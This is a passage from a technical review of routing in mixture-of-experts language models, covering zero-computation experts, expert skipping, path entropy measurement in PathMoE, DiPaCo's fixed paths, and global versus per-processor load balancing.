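The router scores these alongside the ordinary experts and selects the top k from the combined list. Suppose k is 2, and for one token the router selects an ordinary expert with probability 0.5 and a zero expert with probability 0.3. The layer outputs 0.5 times the ordinary expert's output, using half the usual computation. For another token, the router may select two zero experts. The layer then outputs zero, and because a transformer adds each layer's output to its input, the token's vector passes through unchanged. The router always selects two experts, but 0, 1 or 2 of them may require computation.

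An ordinary load-balancing loss would push the router to use all the experts equally, including those that do nothing. Jin and colleagues therefore gave the zero-computation experts a different weight, τ, in the loss. If a layer has 16 working experts and 4 zero-computation experts, the intended share of selections for the working ones is:

16τ / (16τ + 4)

With τ at 0.75, this share is 12/16, or 75%, so a token gets 1.5 working experts on average. A model of this kind with 7 billion total parameters averaged 53.1 on a set of benchmarks, against 52.3 for an ordinary MoE of the same size, and its experts took 22% less time to run. Skipping too much work lowered performance. With τ at 0.1, the smallest model scored 43.4, against 44.3 for its ordinary counterpart.

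Jin and colleagues then counted the working experts for more than 60,000 tokens. Verbs tended to get many, with "touch" averaging 1.77 out of a possible 2. Most nouns got between 1.5 and 1.7, and word fragments such as "pper" usually got fewer than 1.5. The model had learned to vary its computation in a way that at least partly matches how much meaning a token carries.

### Keeping the average at eight

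Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) applies the same idea to a much larger model, with 560 billion total parameters. Its zero-computation experts all copy their input to their output. For each token, the router selects 12 experts per layer, with a target average of 8 working experts. The model uses 18.6 billion parameters for a token that gets no working experts and 31.3 billion for one that gets 12 in every layer. An average of eight gives 18.6 + (8/12) × 12.7, or about 27 billion, which matches the average Meituan reports.

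To hold the average at 8, Meituan adapted the bias method that DeepSeek uses for load balancing. After each training step, the bias of working expert i changes by:

μ · (8/12 · 1/N − sᵢ)

Here N is the number of working experts, sᵢ is the share of all selections that went to expert i, and μ sets the size of the adjustment. With 100 working experts, each has a target share of 0.67%. If an expert received 1%, its bias falls by 0.0033μ, which makes it less likely to be selected next time. When every working expert is at its target, together they receive two thirds of the selections and the zero-computation experts receive the other third, so there is no need to adjust the zero-computation experts' biases.

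After about 20 billion tokens of training, the average settled within 1% of 8. Meituan found that without such control, the model tended to use its zero-computation experts too little. This supports one of Cook and colleagues' main findings, that a network with low-compute routes available won't make good use of them without some extra pressure.

The control fixes only the average number of working experts per token, so the router can still assign more to some tokens than to others. The standard deviation grew to about 3 during training, so a token one standard deviation below the mean gets about 5 working experts in a layer, and a token one standard deviation above gets about 11.

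To test whether this flexibility helps, Meituan trained two smaller models with the same average computation. One used exactly 8 experts and 6 billion active parameters for every token. The other made 12 selections per token, of which an average of 8 were working experts, and its active parameters ranged from 4.2 to 7.0 billion. The flexible model had consistently lower error on held-out text, and extra computation can't explain the improvement because the average was the same. However, Meituan shows the difference only as a gap between two curves, and there is no equivalent comparison for the full 560-billion-parameter model.

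In the first layer of LongCat-Flash, function words, numbers and punctuation received less computation than other tokens. This pattern was weaker in the last layer. There, in a Chinese passage, tokens just before punctuation marks tended to receive less computation. Meituan suggests that early layers respond to the token itself and later layers to how hard the next token is to predict. It also found that the model used more working experts on average for English text than for Chinese or mathematical text, which suggests that it does not reserve computation for tasks that people find difficult.

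In 2026, Kilian and colleagues extended the design to models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images.

### Skipping half the experts in a finished model

LongCat-Flash learned to skip experts during its original training. Lv, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation*, added this ability to two models that were already trained. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of its 128 experts per layer for each token, and GLM-4.7-Flash uses 4 of 64. Lv and colleagues added 64 zero experts to each MoE layer in the Qwen model and 32 to each MoE layer in the GLM model. They left k unchanged, so each zero expert the router selects replaces a working one.

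The method, called ZEDA, then trains the modified model to imitate the original. The modified model first learns from answers the original generated, then generates its own answers and learns to match the original's probabilities for each token. A further loss pushes the router to give about half of its selections to the zero experts. This loss balances selections only between zero experts and working experts, because forcing the router to use all the working experts equally would disrupt the routing the original model had learned.

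The modified models skipped 51.2% and 53.0% of their expert computation. Lv and colleagues also trained a simpler version that halved the number of experts for every token. These are the average scores on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, programming and instruction following:

| Model | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9 | 72.5 |
| Half the experts for every token | 73.0 | 70.9 |
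| ZEDA | 74.2 | 71.8 |

ZEDA lost only 0.7 points on each model. But the simpler version lost less than two, so most of the saving didn't depend on choosing which tokens to skip. Choosing them reduced the loss by 1.2 points on Qwen and 0.9 on GLM. Losses were larger on some material outside the areas covered in training. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GLM's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 56.8%, while Qwen's barely changed.

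To see where the modified Qwen model skipped experts, Lv and colleagues next recorded the share of zero experts for every token in its answers to 10 prompts from each benchmark. The model skipped fewer experts when its next-token predictions were uncertain, and when its probabilities differed more from the original model's. It skipped more in code and mathematical expressions than in ordinary prose.

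The difficulty of the whole problem made almost no difference. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems with difficulty levels assigned by people, and AIME is a harder mathematics competition:

| Problems | Accuracy | Share of experts skipped |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, level 1 | 95.3% | 51.1% |
| MATH-500, level 2 | 95.6% | 51.8% |
| MATH-500, level 3 | 97.1% | 52.2% |
| MATH-500, level 4 | 94.5% | 52.5% |
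| MATH-500, level 5 | 94.0% | 52.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 79.0% | 52.1% |

If anything, the model used slightly less computation per token on the harder levels, whereas harder tasks had clearly more complex pathways in Cook and colleagues' network.

Lv and colleagues explain their result by how the two parts of the training loss interact. When the modified model's prediction for a token is far from the original's, the imitation loss is large and outweighs the pressure to skip experts. When the two agree, the pressure to skip has more influence. Cook and colleagues' scaled routing cost is also weak while the error is large, but it depends on the error on a whole task, whereas ZEDA's balance shifts from token to token. The results may therefore differ partly because of the training objective, and not only because of the size of the model.

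### Hard tokens and hard tasks

A token is hard if the model has trouble predicting it, and a task is hard if the model has trouble completing it. A task's difficulty can differ from that of its tokens. A solution to a difficult mathematics problem contains many easy tokens, such as the second half of a long word or a number copied from the line above. When the task is a simple request for a story, many tokens are still hard to predict because several next words are equally plausible.

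Two common measures of token difficulty are entropy and loss. Entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction is, and loss measures how low a probability it gave the token that came next. If a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69, and the loss is 0.69 whichever token follows. If it gives one token 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is only 0.06, but the loss is 4.6 if the unlikely token appears. Lv and colleagues used entropy, while Sun and colleagues used loss and got a less clear result.

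In Sun and colleagues' method, expert-threshold routing, each expert has a threshold and processes every token whose score exceeds it. A running average adjusts the threshold so that it admits the intended fraction of tokens, here one in 16. A token may therefore go to no routed experts, one, or several. In a model with 2.4 billion total parameters, the method gave a loss of 2.620, compared with 2.687 for ordinary top-k routing. The top-k model would have needed 1.6 times as many training tokens to match it.

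Sun and colleagues then grouped tokens by their loss and counted the experts that each group used. When each expert selected its highest-scoring tokens from a pool of about 2,000, the number of experts used rose steadily with loss. Under threshold routing, the number changed less, peaking at moderate losses and falling for the tokens with the highest loss. One possible reason is that some tokens, such as an unexpected name, are impossible to predict however much computation the model uses.

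In a smaller model with 575 million parameters, the method that gave the most experts to the hardest tokens had the highest loss, at 2.910, compared with 2.844 for threshold routing and 2.892 for ordinary routing with a balancing loss. When a model generates text, the later tokens in the pool don't exist yet, so Sun and colleagues had to evaluate the model with thresholds that it hadn't used in training. That mismatch accounts for part of the higher loss, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the allocation alone.

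Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Route Expert by Sequence, Not by Token*, found a clearer link between difficulty and computation. When they reduced the number of active experts in the language model OLMoE from 8 to 4, the probabilities of about 60% of tokens hardly changed. These were mostly numbers and function words. The probabilities of another 10% to 15% changed a lot, and these tokens were mostly words that affect the meaning or direction of a text.

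Their method, sequence-level top-k, lets the tokens in a sequence share a budget of experts. With three tokens and k at 2, the budget is six selections per layer. Ordinary routing would give each token two, but sequence-level routing takes the six highest scores wherever they occur, so the tokens might get one, one and four. Each token gets at least one expert and at most k + 2. During generation, the router compares each new token's scores with those of earlier tokens.

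In 10,000 tokens generated by a version of Qwen1.5-MoE trained in this way, tokens with higher entropy received more experts on average. The word "therefore", for example, received more than a plus sign did. The method also improved results, especially when few experts were used. Wen and colleagues trained OLMoE further with each kind of routing and tested it on five tasks. With k at 8, the method's average score was 31.5, compared with 29.7 for ordinary routing. With k at 2, it was 22.0, compared with 14.5.

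The amount of computation also depends on a token's position. Sun and colleagues' models used more experts near the start of a text, while in Wen and colleagues' model the number rose as the answer went on. The number of experts used therefore depends on the routing rule as well as the token's difficulty, so researchers need to compare tokens at similar positions before attributing a difference to difficulty.

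The evidence at the level of whole tasks is weaker and less consistent. Jin and colleagues conclude that easier tasks don't necessarily use fewer working experts, but in their own example, the harder version of a science test, ARC Challenge, used more than ARC Easy. They also found that simpler tasks selected zero experts more often. These results come from a single layer of one model. LongCat-Flash used less computation for mathematics, and ZEDA's results were flat across MATH-500, which is evidence against a general link between difficulty and computation.

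Even if a model gives hard tokens more computation, averaging over a task can hide it. Suppose uncertain tokens get 7 working experts and all others get 3.8. An answer of 1,000 tokens with 50 uncertain ones averages 3.96 working experts per token. If a harder problem has twice as many uncertain tokens, the average rises only to 4.12. That difference would be easy to miss, but it wouldn't explain why ZEDA's averages moved slightly in the opposite direction.

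A language model can also use more computation on a hard task by writing a longer answer. In Cook and colleagues' work, each trial had a fixed length, so the network could use more computation on a hard task only by routing the task through larger experts. The link between task difficulty and pathway complexity may therefore depend on a restriction that language models don't have. A fair comparison would count the computation for the whole answer as well as the average per token.

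Some evidence supports a related finding, that accuracy falls most on hard tasks when a network loses computing capacity. When Lv and colleagues halved the number of experts for every token in Qwen, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, stayed at 95.4%. Accuracy fell from 71.0% to 67.6% on the 2025 AIME competition, and from 57.1% to 52.9% on a recent set of programming problems. This resembles what happened when Cook and colleagues disabled their network's large experts, although the effect is much smaller and the Qwen model had been retrained to cope with the loss. The pattern also didn't hold everywhere, since GLM's scores rose on one of its two sets of recent programming problems.

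The number of experts a token used, like learned pathway complexity, doesn't show which experts they were. However, Sun and colleagues found that some experts received a much larger share of tokens from code than from mathematics, or the reverse, which is modest evidence for distinct pathways. This finding doesn't establish that those experts are sufficient for either subject, or that the router selects good experts for hard tokens.

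## Paths across layers in models of 0.9 and 16 billion parameters

Knowing how many experts a token uses isn't enough to tell whether similar tokens use the same ones. To find out, Gu and colleagues at Apple recorded tokens' whole expert paths, from the first layer to the last, in an ordinary MoE with 0.9 billion parameters and in a modified version called PathMoE. PathMoE predicts text better, and some of its common paths handle recognisable kinds of words. But the claim that tokens cluster on a small share of the possible paths is hard to assess, because the sample was far too small to measure how concentrated the tokens are. The researchers also trained both kinds of model at 16 billion parameters, but at that size they compared only benchmark scores.

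### Sharing one router between layers

The smaller models have 24 layers of 16 experts each, which allows 16²⁴, or about 10²⁹, possible paths if only the top expert in each layer is recorded. Four experts process each token in each layer, and recording all four would give about 10⁷⁸ possibilities. The larger models have 28 layers of 64 experts each, which allows about 4 × 10⁵⁰ paths, again counting only the top expert. Gu and colleagues regard the vast number of unused paths as a waste.

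One remedy is to choose experts once for a block of layers and reuse the choice throughout the block. With blocks of eight layers, this leaves only 16³ = 4,096 paths. In the researchers' tests, reusing choices did worse than PathMoE, in which the layers of a block share a router's weights but experts are still chosen separately at each layer. With blocks of four, PathMoE has six routers for its 24 layers. Each layer has its own experts, so expert 5 in one layer has different weights from expert 5 in the next.

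The choices within a block are similar because of the transformer's residual connections: if x is a token's vector and u is a layer's output, the next layer receives x + u. A shared router with weights W then gives the scores:

W(x + u) = Wx + Wu

The first term is the previous layer's scores, so the router's choice changes only if the second term is large enough to reorder them. This leaves out the rescaling that transformers usually apply first. Suppose four experts score 2, 0, 1 and −1 and k is 2, so the router selects experts 1 and 3. If the layer's update changes the scores by −0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, they become 1.8, 0.5, 1.1 and −0.7, and the router selects the same two. If the next update adds −0.3, 0.9, 0 and 0.2, the scores become 1.5, 1.4, 1.1 and −0.5, and expert 2 replaces expert 3. In an ordinary MoE, each layer's router has its own weights, so the scores can be completely different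 at the next layer even if the token's vector has barely changed.

### How much the predictions improve

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A perplexity of 12 is equivalent, on average, to choosing between 12 equally likely tokens. At 0.9 billion parameters, PathMoE with blocks of four layers reached 12.29, compared with 12.91 for the ordinary model, a difference of about 0.05 in loss. Blocks of four also gave the best average accuracy of the six block sizes tested, which ranged from one layer to all 24.

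Gu and colleagues report that PathMoE improved average accuracy on eight benchmarks by 2.1 percentage points. However, that figure compares PathMoE trained without a load-balancing loss with an ordinary model trained with one. Their appendix has all four combinations:

| Average accuracy | With balancing loss | Without balancing loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MoE | 47.53% | 47.98% |
| PathMoE, blocks of four | 48.14% | 49.62% |

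Sharing routers adds 0.6 points when both models use the loss and 1.6 points when neither does. Scores varied by about 0.3 points between checkpoints of the same model, and separately trained copies might vary more. On a second training data set, the best version of PathMoE beat the ordinary model by 0.8 points.

The researchers conclude that PathMoE doesn't need a balancing loss. Dropping it would remove one influence on the routing. But the ordinary model also scored slightly higher without the loss, although it improved more erratically during training. So at this size, neither model collapsed badly enough to hurt its scores, though benchmark scores don't measure how evenly the experts share the load.

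At 16 billion parameters, with 2.13 billion active, PathMoE averaged 50.34% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 48.39% for the ordinary model, and did better on ten of them. Three of the ten, CommonsenseQA, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA, account for more than 60% of the total gain. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, PathMoE scored only slightly higher, at 35.64% compared with 35.27%. Neither model was trained with a balancing loss, so this comparison doesn't show how a conventionally trained 16-billion-parameter model would have done.

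Sharing routers thus still helped in a model with 18 times as many total parameters. This doesn't show that better paths caused the benefit, since sharing also reduces the number of router weights and trains each router on signals from several layers.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that the layout of the routes matters much in general. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared five routing layouts in models of 76 to 84 million parameters. In some, a token passed through one layer's experts several times, and the router chose again each time. Over 15 training runs, all five layouts had perplexities between 33.9 and 34.8. A version whose experts had fixed, random positions in the routing space still reached 35.0. A standard router with about five times as many routing weights did better, at 32.8, and most of its advantage came from the extra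 weights. They didn't vary how layers shared routers, though, so their result doesn't contradict PathMoE's.

### Why seven million tokens are too few

To measure concentration, Gu and colleagues recorded the paths of 7.18 million tokens in each 0.9-billion-parameter model and calculated the entropy of the paths in bits:

H = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the share of the sampled tokens that followed path i. The researchers call 2ᴴ the effective path space. It is the number of equally common paths that would have the same entropy, so it equals the number of paths in the sample when all of them are equally common.

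| | Ordinary MoE | PathMoE, blocks of four |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 22.20 bits | 21.14 bits |
| Effective path space | 4.82 million | 2.31 million |
| Different paths observed | 6,263,708 | 5,109,282 |

With a sample of 7.18 million tokens, the highest entropy this method can return is log₂(7,180,000), or about 22.8 bits, which occurs when every token follows a different path. The true entropy would be 96 bits if all 16²⁴ paths were equally likely, but the gap between that figure and the measured 22 bits doesn't show that the paths are concentrated, because the method would return at most 22.8 bits even in that case.

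For example, if eight tokens follow eight different paths, the estimate is 3 bits, whether the model has eight paths or a trillion. If two of the eight tokens share a path, the estimate falls to 2.75 bits. In both cases, the calculation assigns zero probability to every unobserved path.

Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) reports that it has a substantial negative bias when the sample is too small. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) attributes most of the error to outcomes missing from the sample. The ordinary model's 22.20 bits is only 0.6 bits below the ceiling, so the figure mainly reflects the number of tokens in the sample.

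The counts of different paths confirm that the sample is too small. In the ordinary model, 7.18 million tokens followed 6.26 million different paths. Each repeated path accounts for at least two tokens, so at least 5.3 million paths must have appeared only once, accounting for about 74% of the tokens. In PathMoE, at least 3.0 million paths appeared only once, accounting for 42% of the tokens.

The Good–Turing rule uses the share of tokens on paths seen only once to estimate the probability that the next token will follow a new path. By this rule, a new token would have at least a 74% chance of following an unseen path in the ordinary model, and at least a 42% chance in PathMoE. The rule assumes that tokens are independent, but *Patterns behind Chaos* (2025) found that adjacent tokens tend to use the same experts in the higher layers of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Llama 4 and Kimi K2. New documents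 might therefore contain even more new paths.

Routing was far from uniform. If every path were equally likely, almost certainly no two tokens in a sample of this size would share one, but many did. PathMoE also repeated paths more often than the ordinary model did.

The measured gap of 1.06 bits could be much too small. If one model had 2³⁰ equally likely paths and another had 2⁴⁰, their true entropies would differ by 10 bits, but estimates from 7.18 million tokens would differ by less than 0.01 bits. In principle, the model with the lower estimate could even have the higher true entropy, because a small sample can give a low estimate for a model with a few very common paths and an enormous number of rare ones.

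More tokens would not solve the problem for 24 layers. *Consistency of the Plug-In Estimator of the Entropy Rate for Ergodic Processes* (2016) cites a result that no method can reliably estimate the entropy of S possible outcomes from fewer than about S / log S independent samples. Ignoring the constant in that rule, seven million tokens are enough for about six layers of 16 experts, or 17 million possible paths. Measuring concentration over short stretches of layers would be more meaningful, and also practical in larger models.

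Even when concentration is measured well, it may not come from training. Cowsik, He and Gromov (2025), in *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, trained small image and language models in which a token can pass through modules in any order. In the language model, the frequency of a path was roughly proportional to its rank to the power −1.2, so the tenth most common path was about 6% as common as the first. An untrained model with random weights gave a similar curve with an exponent of −1, which puts the tenth path at 10%. Training increased the concentration, but much of it was already present. PathMoE's concentration also needs to be compared with that of an untrained model, because sharing a router makes routing in neighbouring layers similar even before training.

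### What tokens on the same path have in common

Gu and colleagues next examined which tokens followed the common paths. They sorted words into 23 categories using word lists and spelling patterns. One list contains speech verbs such as "said" and "explained", and another contains words for times and dates. Any word ending in "-ly" that isn't on another list counts as an adverb. They displayed the most frequent words on a selection of paths. Some paths mostly handled punctuation, and others mostly handled names of people, speech verbs or function words. Nobody had trained the routers to make these distinctions. Similar but less distinct groups appeared in the ordinary model.

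This is specialisation by token type, which depends on the word regardless of context, so the categories can't distinguish the month of May from the verb "may". A router could produce many of these groups by recognising individual words. The evidence also covers only paths common enough to examine. By the count above, at most 26% of the ordinary model's tokens followed a path that appeared more than once, and at most 58% of PathMoE's did.

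Ye and colleagues provide better evidence, from larger models, that paths also reflect meaning. They followed 500 instances of the colon through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The colon took visibly different routes depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or declared a type in code. Since the token was always the same, the router must have been responding to its context.

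They also collected nine-layer paths for about 10 million tokens in gpt-oss-20b, a model with 20 billion parameters. Tokens with identical paths often had related meanings, even in different languages. One path grouped the English word "overseas" with two Chinese words for the same idea, and another grouped words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages.

Using nine layers instead of all 24 makes repeated paths more common, but nine layers of 32 experts still allow about 3.5 × 10¹³ paths. So these groups also come only from paths that happened to repeat. They are evidence that tokens on the same path tend to be related, but related tokens could still be scattered over thousands of different paths. A pathway for a task would have to combine those paths, and neither study tested whether the experts on them are sufficient for any task.

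### Training with only 10, 100 or 500 paths

In a more direct experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a 0.9-billion-parameter PathMoE with blocks of eight layers for 5,000 steps, 1.25% of the full run, and identified its most common paths. They then continued training with routing restricted to the top 10, 100 or 500 of these paths.

| Paths allowed | Average accuracy | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
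| 10 | 46.22% | 39.34% | 40.87% |
| 100 | 48.18% | 47.04% | 45.10% |
| 500 | 48.86% | 48.24% | 47.58% |
| All | 48.71% | 47.76% | 46.42% |

In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and in LAMBADA it predicts the passage's last word. Restricting the model to 10 paths clearly lowered its scores on both. The average score fell less because scores on some other tests barely changed or rose. With 500 paths, the model did as well as with no restriction.

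The experiment shows that the model could learn to manage with 500 paths, at least for these benchmarks. It doesn't establish the researchers' inference that the model naturally concentrates on a moderate number of specialised paths. Their unrestricted PathMoE with blocks of four used millions of paths, and its estimated routing entropy was 21 bits, which is probably too low. Routing restricted to 500 paths has an entropy of at most 9 bits.

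The restriction resembles a lenient self-sufficiency test, because the model had almost its entire training run to adapt, whereas Cook and colleagues removed experts from their small network after training. The paths also weren't matched to tasks. A stricter test would take a fully trained model, keep only the common paths for one task, such as arithmetic, and test it on that task without further training.

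### Agreement between layers

Gu and colleagues use "consistency" to mean agreement between the layers of one model, whereas Cook and colleagues' first test is for consistency between separately trained models. To measure agreement, Gu and colleagues first renumbered the experts so that the numbers matched as well as possible from layer to layer. They then divided the number of experts used by both of two consecutive layers by the number used by at least one of them. If one layer uses experts 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the next uses 1, 2, 3 and 7, both use three of the five experts, so the agreement is 60%.

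The average was about 79% for PathMoE and 48% for the ordinary model. PathMoE's average is higher largely because of its design. The ordinary model's average is more interesting, because choosing four of 16 experts at random in each layer would give only about 16%. Its routers' choices are clearly related, even though the routers have separate weights.

Other measurements differ on how strong this relationship is. *Expert Coupling in MoE Pretraining* (2026) examined a model with 128 experts per layer, two of them active, after about 2,000 training steps. In layer 8, 112 of the 128 experts each sent at least 30% of their tokens to a single expert in layer 9. The median share was 48%, compared with the 1.6% expected if the choices were unrelated. By contrast, *Omni-Router*, an earlier speech-recognition project at Apple, reported that the choices in most layers were not strongly correlated.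 Sharing one router across that system's layers reduced word errors by 8.2% relative to a Switch Transformer.

The difference may depend on what information each router uses. In six released models with 7 to 106 billion parameters, Ye and colleagues split each token's vector into the part that affects the current router's scores and the part that doesn't. The first part predicted the current layer's top expert almost perfectly, but the next layer's top expert only about 35% of the time. The second part predicted the next layer's top expert 65% to 75% of the time.

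Consecutive routers in these models respond to largely different information. Ye and colleagues argue that this variety lets a series of crude choices add up to a precise meaning. PathMoE gives several consecutive layers the same router, which works against this variety, yet it predicts text better. Either variety between neighbouring layers matters less than Ye and colleagues suppose, or sharing a router across blocks of four layers leaves enough of it.

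Gu and colleagues also tested what happens when tokens go to the wrong experts, by shuffling the expert numbers in each layer with a given probability. When they shuffled every layer, perplexity rose by 5,328% in the ordinary model and by 237% in PathMoE. Starting from the perplexities above, it would rise to about 700 in the ordinary model and 41 in PathMoE.

The PathMoE paper describes its models as both more specialised and more robust. But if a model still works moderately well when its tokens go to the wrong experts, one likely explanation is that its experts are more alike. The paper's measure of specialisation can't rule this out, because it is based on how often a token uses the same expert number in different layers. A token that used expert 5 in all 24 layers would count as perfectly specialised, even though it had passed through 24 separate experts, each of which might process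 every kind of text. A better test would be to remove the experts on one path and check which tokens the model then predicts less accurately.

The measurements of path entropy, word categories, restricted routing, agreement between layers and shuffling all come from the 0.9-billion-parameter models. At 16 billion parameters, the researchers report higher benchmark scores and successful training without a balancing loss. Both results are consistent with path structure persisting in the larger model, but they don't measure that structure.

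### DiPaCo's 256 fixed paths

In *DiPaCo*, an earlier paper from Google DeepMind, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a language model around a fixed set of paths. They wanted to train it on many groups of processors with slow connections between them. They divided a 12-block transformer into two levels and made 16 versions, or modules, of each. Choosing one module from each level gives 16 × 16 = 256 paths, and each path is a complete language model with 150 million parameters.

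The system assigns whole documents to paths using only their first 32 tokens. At first, it groups documents with similar openings. Once the paths are partly trained, the researchers check which path best predicts each document in a separate sample. They train a classifier to make that choice from the opening, then use it to redistribute all the documents. Each path trains on its own share, and the system averages the copies of each shared module every few hundred steps or fewer.

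With one path per text, the model reached a perplexity of 12.2, compared with 16.2 for a single 150-million-parameter model and 11.41 for a dense model with 1.3 billion. When the router could choose a new path every 64 tokens during testing, perplexity fell to 11.38, and every 16 tokens to 11.26. So the best path changes within a text, even though each path had trained on whole documents. (These perplexities aren't comparable with PathMoE's, because the data and tokens differ.)

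Douillard and colleagues also tested paths that shared no modules. After 10,000 steps, perplexity was 14.6 with 8 independent paths and 13.9 with 16, but it rose to 14.2 with 256 because each path had too little text and began to memorise it. Sharing modules avoided this, because 16 paths trained each module in the 16 × 16 version. Fully separate paths therefore become more prone to memorisation as their number grows, unless the amount of training data grows too.

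DiPaCo's paths are self-sufficient by design, since only one runs at a time, and assigning documents to paths pushes the paths to be distinct. The model is evidence that such paths can work well in a language model, but not that an ordinary MoE would form them, because the researchers created them. Training took 45% less time than training the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but only because hundreds of paths trained in parallel, and it used considerably more computation than an efficient dense model would need for the same perplexity.

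The experiments covered one path size and one data set, and nobody appears to have published a larger DiPaCo since. Some of the same researchers later led Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced in April. It develops the project's other aim, training across scattered and mismatched hardware. In its experiments, models trained on a mix of older and newer chips running at different speeds were as good as those trained on a single type of chip.

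## Load balancing over small and large batches

DiPaCo routes each whole document along a single path. In an ordinary MoE, load balancing can instead push the router to spread every document over all the experts, depending on how much text is used to measure each expert's load. When Qiu and colleagues and DeepSeek balanced the load over a large, mixed batch instead of a few sequences, their experts specialised more by subject domain. So earlier large models probably lacked such specialisation partly because of how they were trained, and not only because of their size.

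### Balancing on each processor

Cook and colleagues' network is small enough to fit on one processor, which can count expert selections over the whole training batch. Developers of large models split each batch across many processors. One update of the weights may use a thousand sequences of text (the global batch), but each processor handles only a few at a time.

Qiu and colleagues found that most open-source training software calculated the balancing loss for each of these small batches and averaged the results. A small batch often comes from a single domain, because developers usually pack similar texts together. The loss then pushes the router to spread even a batch of pure code across all the experts.

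Suppose a layer has four experts and k is 1. The router splits mathematics evenly between experts 1 and 2, and code evenly between experts 3 and 4, with near-certainty about every token. One processor has only mathematics and another has the same amount of code. On the first, experts 1 and 2 each have a token share of 1/2 and an average probability of 1/2, and the other two have zero:

loss for mathematics = 4 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 0 + 0) = 2

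The loss for code is also 2, so the average is 2. But over both batches together, every expert gets a quarter of the tokens and the loss is 1, as in the earlier example of arithmetic and French. So only the small-batch loss penalises this division of labour. The penalty grows as the division gets finer. If ten equally common domains each had their own tenth of the experts, the small-batch loss would be 10 and the global loss would still be 1.

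To calculate the global loss, the processors need to exchange only one count per expert in each layer. Each processor then combines the global token shares with its own average probabilities. In the example, the global shares are all 1/4, so the mathematics processor's loss is 1/4 × 4 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 1. It would be 1 however the router divided mathematics between the experts, because the probabilities always sum to 1. The loss therefore does not penalise the router for specialising.

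If there are too few processors to handle the global batch at once, each one works through several small batches before the update. Qiu and colleagues approximated the global loss by keeping a running count of expert selections over these batches.

### Tests at 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters

Qiu and colleagues, most of whom worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared the two kinds of balancing at three model sizes. The smallest model has 64 experts per layer and the others have 160. All of them run four of these experts for each token, plus four shared experts. Each sequence contains 4,096 tokens. The arrows in the table show the change from small-batch to larger-batch balancing:

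| Total parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.167 → 8.038 | 41.6% → 43.5% | 13.6% → 15.3% |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.347 → 7.198 | 49.0% → 49.8% | 21.3% → 25.4% |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.778 → 5.603 | 60.0% → 60.8% | 48.1% → 54.3% |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128, with a running count | 5.862 → 5.779 | 55.0% → 57.3% | 42.1% → 46.3% |

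The benefit doesn't obviously shrink in larger models. With 400 billion training tokens, perplexity fell by 2.0% in the 3.4-billion-parameter model and 3.0% in the 15-billion-parameter one. With 120 billion tokens, it fell by 1.6% in the smallest model and 1.4% in the largest. The comparison isn't exact, because the models also differ in number of experts and batch size. The GSM8K scores are noisy, since the 3.4-billion-parameter model scored 28.8% with balancing over 128 sequences, higher than with 512.

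Most of the improvement came from the first increases in batch size, and progress slowed after 128 sequences. Increasing the batch from two sequences to eight helped more than running six experts per token instead of four, which requires 50% more expert computation.

A larger batch contains more tokens, which makes the measured loads less noisy, but it also contains more varied text. To find out which mattered, Qiu and colleagues calculated the loads from a random sample of tokens from the global batch. The sample was only as large as a small batch, so it had the variety of the global batch without the extra tokens.

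| Perplexity, 3.4 billion parameters | 120 billion training tokens | 400 billion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 8.167 | 7.383 |
| Random sample of the same size | 8.041 | 7.214 |
| Global batch | 8.038 | 7.198 |

The random sample gave 98% of the improvement in the first case and 91% in the second. Variety therefore accounts for nearly all of the benefit. (The small batches in the second column have two sequences, so the figure differs from the one in the previous table.)

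Weakening the small-batch loss did not have the same effect. Halving its weight lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.154, and cutting it to an eighth of the original gave 8.159. This may help explain why *Slicing and Dicing* found that balancing settings barely affected prediction, since the settings it compared were the weight of the loss and the size of the bias adjustment.

### Which experts handle which domains

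Qiu and colleagues looked for specialisation by domain by counting how often tokens from different kinds of text selected each expert. With small-batch balancing, tokens from English literature selected all the experts nearly equally often. Tokens from code and mathematics selected a few experts somewhat more often, but no expert's frequency exceeded 0.15. With global balancing, many experts had frequencies above 0.2 for mathematics. If these frequencies are shares of tokens, even use in the 3.4-billion-parameter model would give each expert a frequency of 4/64, or about 0.06.

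Related domains also shared experts. Chinese law, Chinese literature and Chinese instructions had many of the same frequent experts, which hardly overlapped with those for code. General English text had few frequent experts of its own. This is fairly good evidence that the pathways are distinct, but much weaker evidence that they are self-sufficient, because Qiu and colleagues didn't remove any experts. They acknowledge that their analysis relies mainly on how often experts were selected and lacks more rigorous validation.

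The timing of the change matters too. Qiu and colleagues trained the 3.4-billion-parameter model for 100,000 steps and switched between balancing 2 and 512 sequences partway through:

| Balancing | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Small-batch throughout | 7.383 |
| Small-batch, then global after 50,000 steps | 7.322 |
| Small-batch, then global after 10,000 steps | 7.283 |
| Global throughout | 7.199 |
| Global, then small-batch after 50,000 steps | 7.373 |

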